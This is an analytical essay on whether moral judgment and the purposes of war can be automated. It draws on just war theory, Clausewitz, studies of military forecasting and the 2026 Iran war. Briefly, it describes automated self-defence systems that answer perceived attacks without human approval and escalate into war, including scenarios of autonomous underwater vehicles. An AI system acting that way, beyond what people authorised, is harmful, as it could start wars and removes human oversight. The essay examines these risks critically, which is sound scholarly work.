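# Can moral judgment and the purposes of war be automated? The limits of AI in strategic decision-making

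## What automating a decision about war would mean

Military artificial intelligence is the use of computer systems by armed forces for work that once took human intelligence, such as finding vehicles in satellite images, translating intercepted calls, drawing up lists of targets and comparing plans. Most public debate about it concerns weapons that pick and attack targets on their own. A newer debate concerns the choice to go to war, or to widen, limit or end one. A widely held view is that machines may do much of the analysis behind such a choice, but that the choice itself, its purpose and the responsibility for it stay with people. People who hold this view often say that the decision cannot be automated. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which decision they mean, and even more on what they mean by "cannot".

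### Levels of decision

Military writers sort decisions into three levels. A tactical decision concerns a single engagement, as when a battery commander decides whether to fire at a launcher that a drone has just found. An operational decision concerns a campaign, as when a headquarters decides to attack the enemy's air defences for two weeks before turning to the missile factories. A strategic decision concerns whether to use armed force, why, and how much loss and expense to accept. A cabinet makes strategic decisions when it decides whether to fight a neighbour over a blockaded port, and later whether to accept a ceasefire.

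Whether a decision about war is tactical or strategic depends on the question it answers, and the size of the act is a poor guide. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, they struck more than 1,000 targets in a day, including the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. The choice to kill the leader of a state was strategic, but finding and hitting him was a tactical problem.

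Success at one level also does not ensure success at the next. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official as saying that US forces hit 13,000 Iranian targets in 38 days with the help of the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled platform. By July the American commander in the region had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Yet in late November Iran was still attacking US forces and the few oil tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that the systems do not address whether more strikes bring strategic success. One war is thin evidence about what faster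 targeting can achieve under a better strategy, but it suggests that the number of targets is a poor measure of how a war is going.

### The vocabulary of just war

Most of the terms used in moral argument about these choices come from the just war tradition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, just war theory is a middle path between pacifism and realism (roughly, the view that morality has no place in relations between states), meant both to justify at least some wars and to limit them. *Jus ad bellum* covers when a state may start a war, *jus in bello* how it may fight, and *jus post bellum* how the war should end and what the winner owes the defeated. A more recent term, *jus ad vim*, covers limited force short of war, such as a single missile strike or a temporary no-fly zone. International law has a roughly parallel structure, in which the UN Charter prohibits the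 resort to force, with stated exceptions, and international humanitarian law governs the fighting.

Besides a just cause and a legitimate authority, a just war must meet several conditions, three of which Hurka (2014) sets out in *Proportionality and Necessity*. The war must have a reasonable hope of success, since otherwise its destruction serves no purpose. The destruction must be proportionate to the benefits. And war must be a last resort, so it is unjust if diplomacy or some other less destructive means would have secured the same benefits. Within a war, each act must also be proportionate and necessary, and combatants must distinguish civilians from fighters. If the only alternative to fighting is submission, last resort and proportionality become the single question of whether the expected benefit of fighting outweighs the expected cost of giving in (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,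 *Notes to War*).

Some of these conditions seem much better suited to a computer than others. Whether a war will succeed or a limited strike will escalate seems to be a question for forecasting. In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, Renic (2026) identifies these two principles as the ones that seem most open to a machine's probabilistic reasoning, but argues that this appearance is misleading. Proportionality also requires a forecast of the harm, but somebody then has to weigh that harm against a quite different kind of good, such as a people's independence.

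### Two routes into the decision

Toni Erskine of the Australian National University and Steven Miller of Harvard have been urging scholars to shift their attention "from AI on the battlefield to AI in the war-room". Their paper *Computer says, “war”* (2026) defines AI as the capacity of machines to imitate aspects of intelligent human behaviour, and describes two ways existing systems could enter a state's decision to fight.

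One way to automate a decision about war is automated self-defence. A government authorises a machine to answer an attack without waiting for a person, typically because the attack, such as a cyber attack, would be over before a person could react. The machine detects what it classes as aggression, selects a response and carries it out. If it has misread the situation, its response starts a war. Erskine and Miller cite the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, who works through cases in which uncrewed underwater vehicles escalate against each other until their governments are at war. In one of her scenarios, this happens partly because an autonomous vehicle cannot recognise a warning shot as a message, as a human captain would.

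When a decision about war is automated, people still choose to deploy the system, set its thresholds and accept the risk that it will fire. But they make these choices in advance, for a whole class of cases, without knowing which case will come up. When a crisis comes, no leader considers whether that particular crisis is worth a war.

The other route is through decision-support systems, software that gives people assessments, predictions or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stop Saying "AI"* that such systems date from the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees. Developers now train them on large bodies of data, and vendors advertise language models that write the briefings. To show where the software has influence, Wood and colleagues use the American colonel John Boyd's "OODA loop", in which a decision-maker observes,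 orients, decides and acts. The software mostly helps with observing and orienting, by turning raw intelligence into a coherent picture. It can also play a part in deciding, by generating courses of action and ranking them.

In this form of automation, a president or cabinet still gives the order, but software has already helped them decide which troop movements look like preparation for an attack, how likely the attack is, and which responses are worth discussing. As early examples, Erskine and Miller mention reports that the consultancy Rhombus Power and contractors working with US special forces have tested machine-learning systems for anticipating an adversary's attacks.

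Officials often describe the safeguard as a "human in the loop", meaning that no action follows until a person approves it. A decision-support system meets this condition by definition, whereas an automated defence has nobody in the loop at the moment it acts. The condition requires only approval, so a leader who accepts a recommendation in ten seconds without understanding where it came from meets it as fully as one who spends a day questioning the evidence.

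In 2024, Erskine and Miller's *AI and the Decision to Go to War* called the influence of AI on decisions to start wars limited and indirect. In the 2026 article they call a more direct role "imminent and inevitable", though they grant that their proposal is still speculative. Their reasons are that courts, hospitals and airlines already rely on such systems, that judging threats and predicting consequences is much of what a decision to go to war requires, that no state wants to fall behind its rivals, and that the large AI companies now sell to defence ministries. These are good reasons to expect the change, but they don't show that it is inevitable. Several governments under the same competitive pressure have pledged to keep the launch of nuclear weapons in human hands, although those pledges don't restrict advice from machines. Outsiders will also have trouble telling when the change has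 happened, because cabinets discuss war in secret.

AI can also influence these choices without automating any part of them, by changing the situation a leader faces. If AI improves sensors and makes submarines or mobile missile launchers easier to find, a leader may feel tempted to strike first or fear that an enemy might.

### What militaries use now

The public record for late 2026 is fullest for the United States, and most of the uses it describes are tactical or operational. Maven, supplied by Palantir, merges intelligence and sensor data for commanders and speeds up targeting; Harper reports that it had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 in September. The Pentagon now also uses it for logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, describes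 the first department-wide deployments of leading commercial models tuned for military work, and Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, describes a trial of AI for handling classified information. Much of this follows from a January 9 strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon is now named. The memo orders seven flagship projects, including AI models for three million staff and AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and calls for new commercial models to be in service within 30 days of their public release. According to the Department of War's release *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents scan intelligence continuously and offer commanders options within seconds, but do not themselves select or strike targets. Other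 armed forces use comparable tools; Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* lists Ukraine, Gaza and Iran as places where advanced militaries use them.

"Project Grant", one item in the January memo, is meant to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". The wording is vague, but persuading an adversary not to attack is a strategic matter, and software that advised on how hard to press a rival would be a decision-support system of the kind Erskine and Miller have in mind.

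The term "AI" covers very different machines, and Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one often doesn't hold for another. Lavender, an Israeli system, scores the people in a database by phone metadata, social connections and changes of address, and flags the highest scorers for possible attack. The obvious worry is that soldiers will let it make a grave choice about who may die. That worry applies much less to South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile, which can lock on to a fixed target in an emergency without its operator. The more relevant worry about the missile is whether it recognises targets reliably, which Wood and colleagues doubt because the 800,000 images behind its training would make less than ten hours of film. Neither worry has much to do with software that predicts when an engine will fail.

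The same care is needed at the strategic level. Language models invent facts, which is a reason to distrust a chatbot's briefing on an enemy's intentions but not a radar that classifies incoming missiles. Wood and colleagues would like to drop the word "AI" from these debates as far as possible. That seems right for arguments about reliability, but the general word does no harm in arguments that apply to machines of every design, such as the argument that no machine can be held responsible for a war.

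### Three meanings of "cannot"

Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (March 2026) claimed in its headline that the technology "doesn't lessen the need for human judgment in war". Many people would agree, but for different reasons. They might think that machines judge badly, that machines do not judge at all, or that machines should not do the judging however good they are at it.

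The technical claim is that no machine could make the decision well. Renic supports it by arguing that training data is biased, language models produce falsehoods, errors in opaque systems are hard to find, and what counts as success differs so much between wars that patterns from past cases may not carry over. Renic also acknowledges that human leaders have a dismal record of overrating their chances, and that in 2022 Russian and Western experts alike widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly. A machine could therefore do better than humans without being very good. Results could refute the technical claim. If a system forecast the course of conflicts more accurately than experienced advisers over enough cases, the claim would be false for forecasting, though it might still hold for other parts of the decision. Because wars are rare, it will take a long time to gather enough cases.

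The conceptual claim is that nothing a machine did would count as making the decision. A parrot that says "I promise" has promised nothing, however well it pronounces the words. Erskine and Miller make this kind of claim about language models, writing that they may seem to deliberate and exercise judgment but do neither, and that thinking is impossible for such systems. If they are right, a model's recommendations would not be judgments however good they were, and no test score could show otherwise. A different account of judgment could undermine the claim. Some philosophers hold that judging just is responding to evidence and reasons in the right way, whatever the judge is made of. On that account, performance is evidence of judgment, and whether a machine can judge becomes a technical question. Erskine and Miller support their position by describing how language models statistically predict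 the next symbol, but a further argument is needed to show that a system that works this way cannot exercise judgment.

Even if the conceptual claim is true, it does not make anyone safer, because an automated defence can start a war whether or not it has "decided" anything in the full sense.

The moral claim is that people ought not to give machines the decision, even if machines could make it well. Erskine and Miller fear that leaders will cede responsibility to systems that only simulate the relevant capacities, and Renic fears that relying on such systems will stifle the moral and political wisdom that leaders need. Good performance cannot refute a claim about what people ought to do, but it can refute a premise used to support one. People who object to machines only because they would choose badly would have no objection if machines chose well. Good performance can also make the moral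 claim harder to defend. If a machine's judgment reliably kept states out of disastrous wars, those who would still forbid its use would have to account for the deaths in the wars it would have prevented.

Writers often shift from one kind of claim to another without marking the shift. Renic insists that what a just peace is, and what should be sacrificed for it, are moral and political questions, not technical ones. That is plausible, but it does not by itself exclude machines from answering them. Excluding machines requires a further claim, either the conceptual claim that they cannot answer moral questions or the moral claim that people should not let them. These two claims need separate defences, so each argument from here on is labelled technical, conceptual or moral, according to the claim it supports.

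## Purpose: what a war is for and what counts as success

People often argue that machines cannot decide on war because a war must have a purpose. Software may find the quickest way to destroy an enemy's air force, but somebody must have a reason for wanting it destroyed. The classic source for this argument is Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general who fought against Napoleon. He died in 1831 with his main book unfinished, and his widow published it over the next few years.

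### Purpose, aim and policy

Clausewitz defines war in *On War* as an act of force to make an enemy do our will. A state's purpose (*Zweck*) is what it hopes to gain *by* the war, and its aim (*Ziel*) is what it tries to bring about *in* the war. He writes in the chapter "Absolute and Real War" that nobody acting wisely would start a war without settling both, because they determine its whole course, including the means and effort required.

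Suppose a neighbouring state has seized a province. The purpose of a war may be to get the province back, while its aim may be to defeat the army that holds the province, or to blockade the neighbour's ports until its government gives in. Reaching the aim doesn't guarantee that the war achieves its purpose, since the army may surrender while the people of the province go on fighting, or the neighbour may invade again in five years.

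Clausewitz calls war a continuation of policy by other means because its purpose comes from outside the fighting. The Strategy Bridge's *Logic and Grammar* (2020) takes its title from his comparison of war to a language that has its own grammar but not its own logic. The grammar is roughly what any army must do to fight well, such as massing its forces and keeping them supplied. The logic is the reason for fighting at all, and it comes from policy. Clausewitz also argues that the value of the purpose decides how much a state should sacrifice for it and for how long, and that once the sacrifice exceeds that value, the state must give up the purpose and make peace.

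Clausewitz thinks war involves more than policy. He describes it as a "trinity" of passion (violence, hatred and enmity), chance, and reason, which plays a part because war is an instrument of policy. He associates passion mainly with the people, chance with the commander and the army, and reason with the government, and he warns against any theory that leaves out one of them or fixes the relation between them in advance. Forecasting software has most to offer in dealing with chance. The dispute about purpose concerns reason and how far passion limits its control over war.

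That warning lends some support to The American Interest's *A Clausewitz for Every Season* (2007), which argues that later strategists exaggerated Clausewitz's interest in the link between war and policy and turned it into a formula. But Clausewitz did make the link himself, in a chapter of the last book of *On War* headed "War as an Instrument of Policy". His authority proves nothing about machines, so the argument that people now base on his distinction has to be judged on its own premises.

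### The argument and its premises

It runs roughly as follows:

1. A political purpose justifies the use of force and directs it.
2. A community adopts its purposes, and nobody can read them off data.
3. So analysis can serve a purpose but cannot supply one.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. A government may learn from satellite pictures of troops on a border that an attack is likely, but even better pictures wouldn't show whether holding the border province is worth ten thousand lives. If, as the first premise holds, force needs a purpose both to be justified and to have any direction, then a state that has only analysis doesn't yet have a reason to fight or a way of knowing when to stop.

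The second premise is often false as a description of how states come by their purposes, and its weak point is the word "community." Clausewitz treats policy as representing the interests of the whole community, and sets aside the possibility that it serves the ambition or vanity of those in power. But Associated Press' *After six months of Iran war, US goals have shifted* (2026) recounts how President Trump added an objective, protecting allies in the Middle East, in a social media post in March, after the war had begun.

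It is more plausible as a claim about standing. Only a community, or people with authority to act for it, may commit its members to kill and die for something. This is close to the just war requirement of legitimate authority. It is a moral claim, unlike the claim about data, which is conceptual because it concerns what facts alone can settle.

### Machines that propose purposes

A language model will readily generate possible purposes for a war. If a minister asks what to seek from a border war, it can list a demilitarised zone, a referendum or a change in the neighbour's government, with the case for each. It can also criticise the minister's aims, and might flag the conflict between offering the enemy's leader safe exile and putting that leader on trial.

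The evidence that machines can change how experts think about strategy so far mostly concerns means. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, Alloui-Cros (2022) gives the example of AlphaZero, a chess program that combined familiar principles in ways nobody had thought of. Leading players learned new ideas from it. He also cites Cicero, a program by Meta that reached top results in Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. The rules of both games fix what counts as winning, so the programs could find new ways to win without assessing whether winning was worthwhile.

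A language model can suggest purposes for a war, but suggesting a purpose is different from adopting it. A financial adviser can tell a couple that they can't both retire at fifty and buy a second house, and can propose a third plan they like better, but it becomes their plan only when they adopt it. Human advisers have always had this role in government, and a good idea about what to fight for, or a sound objection to one, is no worse for coming from a machine. Analysis can therefore produce possible purposes and show that a purpose is incoherent or out of reach, but it can't make any of them the purpose of a state.

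A machine might be able to work out what a population wants from polls, elections and what people say online, which would be useful evidence about the purposes people already have. But people polled before a war don't yet know what they will lose in it, and majority support for fighting is not itself a decision to fight.

A harder case is a government that commits in advance to adopting whatever purpose a machine recommends. People would formally adopt the purpose, but in every way that matters to the soldiers, the machine would have supplied it. Nothing in the concept of a purpose prevents this, and a parliament could pass such a law. Anyone who objects has to give a moral argument that a parliament should not do so.

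### Purposes that change during a war

Purposes and analysis also influence each other in practice, whereas the argument seems to assume that purposes come first. Clausewitz writes that the political purpose has to adapt to the means and can change a great deal as a result.

The goals of the Iran war changed as it went on. When it began in February 2026, Trump forecast that it would last four to five weeks. Half a year later, the Associated Press found that one of the main goals was to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil had passed. The war had created this goal, because the strait was open until the fighting started. The destruction of Iran's defence industry was sometimes on the administration's list of goals and sometimes not, officials said less and less about Iran's proxy forces, and in August Trump threatened to bomb Oman, an ally. *Trump's evolving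 endgame for the Iran war, in 6 quotes* (Scribner, 2026) reported that by the end of that month the war centred on an open-ended economic squeeze. In October, Inkstick's *Trump's Searching for a 'Win'* (2026) described Trump as looking for any result he could present as a victory.

This is awkward for the first premise, because it is hard to say that a purpose directs events if it changes to suit them. Some changes are consistent with direction, though. A government follows Clausewitz's advice when it learns that a goal will require more sacrifice than it is worth and settles for less, but not when it takes up a new goal because it needs a reason to continue. Outsiders often can't tell which is happening, and one government may be doing both. The United States has a serious interest in reopening the strait, regardless of how it came to be closed.

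The second premise is also weakened, though less. The closure of the strait changed what the US government wanted, so information does more than help people pursue purposes they already have. But the same news might have led another government to stop fighting. News of the harm a war is causing changes a purpose only when combined with a view of how much the purpose and the harm matter, and the news doesn't contain that view.

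A decision-support system's objective can go out of date. By the summer, software using the February list would have been working toward partly obsolete goals. A machine could well detect this, perhaps sooner than officials who had publicly defended the old list, but someone would still have to decide whether to change the list or the war.

### Wars for honour, identity or revenge

States also fight for reasons that don't look like policy. Renic cites research that identifies revenge, fear, love and frustration as motives for using force. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) starts from fear, honour and interest, the motives Thucydides gave for the Athenian empire, and predicts that such passions will make wars between machines easier to start and harder to finish. Alloui-Cros goes further, arguing that wars start and end in the heart, where he thinks AI has no place.

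A defender of the first premise can try to make these cases fit. Avenging an insult may protect a state's reputation, which is a political good, and so deter the next attacker. This argument works for some wars, but if the defender applies it to every war, "purpose" comes to mean any motive and the premise becomes trivial.

The premise seems false as a description of some wars. It is more defensible as a standard, because revenge has no natural stopping point, and a government that can't say what result it wants can't say when it has achieved it. But even the standard has exceptions. The Jewish fighters of the Warsaw Ghetto in 1943 had almost no hope of defeating the Germans. Many people think they were right to fight anyway, for their dignity and against their murderers. Renic notes that most writers on just war accept something similar, and the US Catholic bishops, in a pastoral letter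 of 1983, allowed that defending key values against great odds may sometimes be justified. A forecast that the ghetto fighters would lose would have been accurate, but irrelevant to whether they should fight.

None of this makes it easier for a machine to supply the reason for a war. A machine has no dead to avenge or honour to defend, and if a people fights for its identity, the reason has to be its own. But the objection does suggest that a cabinet set on revenge might benefit from a system that repeatedly prompted it to consider the attack's consequences. Renic concedes that systems free of grievance and groupthink might help leaders recognise wars they can't win.

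### Success without a common scale

Even if analysis can't supply the purpose of a war, it may be able to predict whether the war will achieve it. The just war tests of success and escalation seem to require such predictions, and Renic's article explains why these tests are less calculable than they look.

Part of Alloui-Cros's case is technical. The Global Firepower ranking compares 145 militaries by size, equipment, money, geography and natural resources, all of which a machine can use well. It has much less useful data on morale, will and luck, which often decide wars. He goes too far in saying that AI cannot compute the will to resist, since desertion rates, recruitment and what prisoners say give some evidence of it, but that evidence is weak and comes late.

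Renic argues that success in war has no universal scale. For Ukraine, it might mean retaking Crimea, recovering everything Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. These outcomes have very different probabilities, so a 70 per cent chance of "success" would have no clear meaning. A system that learns from past wars also needs a definition of success that applies to all of them, but what counts as victory varies from state to state and even between stages of one war.

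Asking about narrower outcomes avoids much of this. For example, whether a government will still hold its capital in a year means nearly the same thing in every war. The small number of comparable cases remains a serious but technical problem. However, somebody has to choose the narrower outcome, and a cabinet that picks the survival of the state over the return of Crimea has chosen what it is fighting for. On this reading, Renic is right that the calculation can't start until someone has answered a question of purpose, though it may still be useful afterwards.

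### The body count in Vietnam

Renic's main historical case is Vietnam, where he thinks American leaders relied on statistics that were often inaccurate or irrelevant, and paid too little attention to Vietnamese history and culture. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, gives more detail. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, brought management methods with him from his time at the Ford Motor Company. Because captured ground meant little in this war, the number of enemy dead became the measure of progress. Units exaggerated the count to please their superiors, and it did not show strategists how determined the Viet Cong were to keep fighting. Douglas Kinnard, a general who later studied the war, found that only 2 per cent of American commanders thought the body count an effective measure of success. Gallitelli also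 repeats an apocryphal story in which officials feed all their figures into a Pentagon computer in 1967 to find out when they will win, and it calculates that they won in 1965.

In Clausewitz's terms, the body count measured progress towards an aim, wearing down the enemy's forces, but officials used it to judge progress towards a purpose, a South Vietnam that could survive on its own. Honest, exact figures would have solved only part of this problem, because Washington still wouldn't have known whether North Vietnam was willing to lose that many men.

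Numbers work much better for battles, which have outcomes that both sides would recognise. Gallitelli points to Christopher Lawrence's study of 752 battles between 1904 and 1991, which found that force ratios, rates of advance and casualty estimates help to explain who won. The mistake is to judge a whole war by such numbers without checking whether the aim still leads to the purpose. In a recent example from the Iran war, Trump said in late March that 90 per cent of Iran's missiles and launchers were gone, and by mid-May the figure for missiles was 82 per cent. Even if either figure was right, Iran could still threaten tankers with what was left.

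### Libya and the question of a just peace

In Vietnam the measure of success was bad. Libya in 2011 is perhaps a more useful case, because a forecast of military success there would have been correct. After the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's government, a NATO coalition intervened. Renic says that the military outcome was never in doubt and that an AI system would surely have predicted it. The regime fell, but the country then fragmented politically, and slave markets later appeared on its coast.

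Renic calls this kind of failure a broken question rather than a broken answer. He worries that a machine's precise answer to "Will we win?" will replace the question of what a just peace would look like and what we should sacrifice for it. Philosophers disagree about the second question. Michael Walzer holds that a war's legitimate ends must include restoring the peaceful state of affairs that existed before it, and Brian Orend adds respect for the rights and traditions of the defeated. Walzer and Orend could agree on every forecast and still disagree about this question, so no forecast will settle it. Renic admits that some people reject the assumption that a war's purpose is to secure a just peace.

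The failure is older than AI, and just war theorists share it. Renic quotes Cian O'Driscoll's complaint that the success test "assumes rather than interrogates the concept of success". Libya also supports a more hopeful conclusion than Renic's. A machine that was good at forecasting might have helped if someone had thought to ask it whether the country would have a working government five years after the bombing. That was a difficult question, but forecasters could address it, and it was more relevant than whether NATO would win.

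### Escalation

Renic's treatment of limited force follows the same pattern but is less convincing. He adopts Daniel Brunstetter's view that a "presumption against escalation" should guide small uses of force, because a strike can set off a war that nobody planned. Machines look attractive here because they can search large amounts of data for signs of how an adversary will respond, and they don't panic or lose their temper. Renic cites Holmes and Wheeler, who think that combining machine analysis with human empathy might help rivals in a nuclear crisis avoid a spiral of fear.

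He contrasts this with "action bias", the tendency to act when doing nothing would be better. Football goalkeepers facing a penalty, for example, tend to dive even when they would do better to stay put. Renic suspects that software which keeps offering options will get leaders into the habit of choosing one. His example is Lavender, the Israeli targeting system, where staff reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike. He concedes that the parallel isn't perfect, and it does seem rather distant. Soldiers working through a long list under pressure are in a different position from a cabinet considering one strike, and software can include "do nothing" among the options it offers.

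The scale problem is also milder for escalation. People can usually agree on whether a limited strike turned into a war, even though they can disagree for decades about whether a war succeeded. The escalation test therefore seems better suited to a machine than the success test. But a machine can't settle how much risk of escalation to accept, because that depends on what the strike is for.

### The human record

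All of this should be compared with how well people do without machines. Renic concedes that people have a dismal record of overconfidence. History alone may exaggerate this overconfidence, because wars that leaders decided against leave fewer traces than the wars they fought, but there is now more direct evidence.

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) draws on 63,130 probability judgments from 1,894 military and civilian officials of more than forty NATO allies and partners. Most questions concerned facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and some were forecasts. When the officials gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true 58 per cent of the time. When they were certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They did worse on forecasts than on questions of fact, although the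 forecasts may have been harder.

Friedman also scored each official by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false) and averaging the results, so a lower score is better. Someone who answers "50 per cent" to everything scores 0.25. The average official scored 0.280, and 68 per cent of officials did worse than 0.25. The statements they rated more likely were true more often, so they did have some knowledge, but their overconfidence cancelled out its benefit to their scores.

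They were also too ready to believe whatever they were asked about. Friedman put some questions in opposite forms to two random groups. For example, one group was asked whether ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and the other whether Boko Haram had killed more than ISIS. The two average answers should have added up to 100 per cent, but they came to 110. If leaders have the same habit, two governments that each ask "Will we win?" may both lean towards yes. Miscalculation of this kind could plausibly cause many wars. Geoffrey Blainey, whom Alloui-Cros cites, held that it causes all of them, but that can't be right if some peoples fight knowing that they will lose.

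These were quick answers in a survey, and a cabinet has more time and more at stake. Careful analysis may remove much of the bias. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found that the analysts were *under*confident. But leaders don't always wait for careful analysis. Friedman cites the 2003 invasion of Iraq, before which senior members of the Bush administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks.

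So a machine could improve on human forecasters without being brilliant. The events it rated 90 per cent likely would only have to happen about 90 per cent of the time. Renic would reply that a better forecast still doesn't settle what to want, which is true, but that is no reason to keep using the worse forecast.

### Tragic sensibility

Renic wants leaders to have a "tragic sensibility", an idea he first developed in *Tragic Reflection, Political Wisdom, and the Future of Algorithmic War* (2024). Leaders with this sensibility recognize that no technology will remove the limits of foresight, that uncertainty is permanent, and that unchecked ambition is dangerous. They also accept that force can't remedy every injustice. Renic thinks that in Vietnam the United States needed a less grandiose vision for the region and more concern for the rights and dignity of the Vietnamese, and that no technology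 could have made up for the lack of these.

Many leaders lacked a tragic sense of military power long before they had AI. In *The Tragic Mind*, Robert Kaplan regards George H. W. Bush as the last American president to think tragically about military power and finds Clinton, the younger Bush, Obama and Trump wanting (reviewed in NDU Press, 2025). Kaplan's ranking is open to dispute, but leaders can be guilty of hubris without AI.

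Talk of tragedy can also become an excuse. In *The Tragedy Trap*, Pelopidas and Renic (2024) define tragedy as a destructive outcome that people with very limited freedom of action cause or enable, and that nobody could have foreseen or avoided. They object that politicians apply the word to harms that people did foresee. One of their cases is the nuclear arms race. Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, warned in April 1945 that the new weapon might destroy modern civilisation, yet the American arsenal grew to 31,000 warheads by 1967. McNamara's Vietnam memoir has "tragedy" in its subtitle, and Gallitelli reports that some critics thought it presented his errors as honest mistakes and played down his responsibility. A tragic sensibility is worth having only if it makes leaders more careful before a disaster.

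Renic thinks that AI will weaken this sensibility by creating false confidence. It might, if the machine gives one number and the briefing leaves out the doubts. But there is some evidence that information can reduce overconfidence. Before the survey, Friedman had a random group of officials spend about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been. They averaged 0.274 on the survey, where lower scores are better, against 0.291 for officials who had not seen this information. Almost all of the improvement came from greater caution. They still did slightly worse than someone who answers "50 per cent" every time, and nobody knows how long the effect lasts. But a system that displayed its own past errors beside each forecast might also make officials more cautious.

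### Poor use or any use

Renic's point about scale counts against any system that gives a single probability of "success", however good its data. It doesn't apply if a cabinet first says which results it cares about and then asks the system about each one separately, such as whether the enemy's army will collapse, whether a government will survive the war or how many people will have fled.

The fear that officials given a numerical forecast will neglect the question of a just peace is a prediction about people's habits. It seems to concern only poor use of forecasts. Renic could answer that careful users slide into poor use, because a percentage is easier to repeat in a meeting than a doubt about the purpose of the war. Vietnam gives him some support, since the people around McNamara were neither stupid nor lazy, but it is only one war, fought with cruder tools. Researchers could test the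 claim by giving groups of officials the same imaginary crisis, with and without a forecast, and recording how long they discussed the peace they wanted. If groups with a forecast reliably spent less time on it, the argument would apply much more widely than it does now.

Renic claims that a just peace is a moral and political question, which rules out handing that question to any machine. But people could still ask machines about almost everything else. His proposals are consistent with this, since he wants governments to protect time for deliberation and find the points where human control fails, and he doesn't ask for a ban. A cabinet could accept nearly all of his argument and still ask a machine what would be left of the Libyan state in five years.

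## Prediction and judgment: why a forecast does not settle a choice

Even with an accurate forecast of a war's effects, a government must still decide whether to fight it. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay use this observation to model how AI will change military decisions. They conclude that greater reliance on AI will make people more important in war, because AI makes forecasts cheap, and cheap forecasts are worth most to an organisation that has good data and knows what it wants.

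### The four parts of a decision

The model divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction here means filling in missing information, so it covers the present as well as the future. Software predicts when it classifies a blurred shape as a tank or estimates the chance that an attack will succeed. Judgment, in the economist's narrow sense, means deciding how much each possible outcome matters. In Lindsay's example from *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), a weather program can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella also depends on how much you mind getting wet and how much you mind carrying the umbrella.

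Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, use bread and butter to explain how prediction relates to data and judgment. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more of it and want more butter to go with it, so economists call butter a "complement" of bread. In their model, data and judgment are complements of prediction. If an intelligence staff goes from producing two forecasts a day to fifty, somebody has to decide which fifty questions are worth asking and what to do about the answers.

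Prediction and judgment make each other more valuable only under certain conditions. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) models a choice between a safe action, whose payoff the decision-maker knows, and a risky one, whose payoff takes time and thought to work out. If the thinking is too hard, the decision-maker takes the safe action whatever the forecast, so better forecasts are worth nothing. If it is so easy that the decision-maker works out every case beforehand, better judgment lowers the value of prediction. Between these extremes, each makes the other more valuable. A little practical evidence for this comes from government. The Washington think tank CNAS (2017) studied a State Department bureau that used forecasts in deciding how much to invest in manual eradication technologies in Colombia. The forecasts had the most impact when they differed from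 the office's consensus and when officials could also quantify intangible benefits.

Prediction can depend on judgment, although the list of four parts suggests that judgment always comes second. *JUDGE* (Miller, Kaplan and Edwards, 1967) describes a system designed at the RAND Corporation to decide which ground units should get air support when there were too few aircraft. Sending planes now is a mistake if a more important request arrives an hour later, so the system has to forecast the arrival of more important requests, which nobody can do without first rating importance. Similarly, a cabinet that asks for the chance of "success" must first decide what counts as success.

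### Where the model expects machines to do well

Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how much good data there is and how clearly people can say in advance what they want.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear judgment | Machines can take over the task, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a weapon attacks the wrong target |
| Difficult judgment | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

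A decision can be automated when the judgment it requires is clear, because one person's judgment can then be applied to thousands of cases. Some medical diagnoses lead to a single obvious treatment, which a developer could write into the software. Treatment for diabetes or depression varies with the patient, so a doctor has to judge each case. An automated defence that responds to cyber attacks without human approval treats every attack as if it had one obvious response.

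A decision to go to war belongs in the bottom right corner. Lindsay supports this with eight conditions for successful machine learning, drawn up by Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell. They include well-defined inputs and outputs, many past examples, clear feedback on clear goals, and a problem that doesn't change quickly. Lindsay thinks war makes all of them hard to meet except tolerance for error. One condition, which rules out tasks that need long chains of reasoning from varied background knowledge, is out of date because current language models handle many such tasks. But there are still few comparable wars to learn from, and people still disagree about goals.

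Still, people don't seem to have much of an advantage when data is sparse. Sparse data hurts human forecasters too, and the officials surveyed in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* were badly overconfident. Any advantage people do have there must come from judgment. Agrawal and colleagues even suggest that the most complex cases may be easier to automate. When nobody can predict the situation or work out the best response, the sensible policy may be a fixed default, which a machine can follow as well as a person can. In foreign policy the obvious default is not to attack, although an enemy can make that dangerous too.

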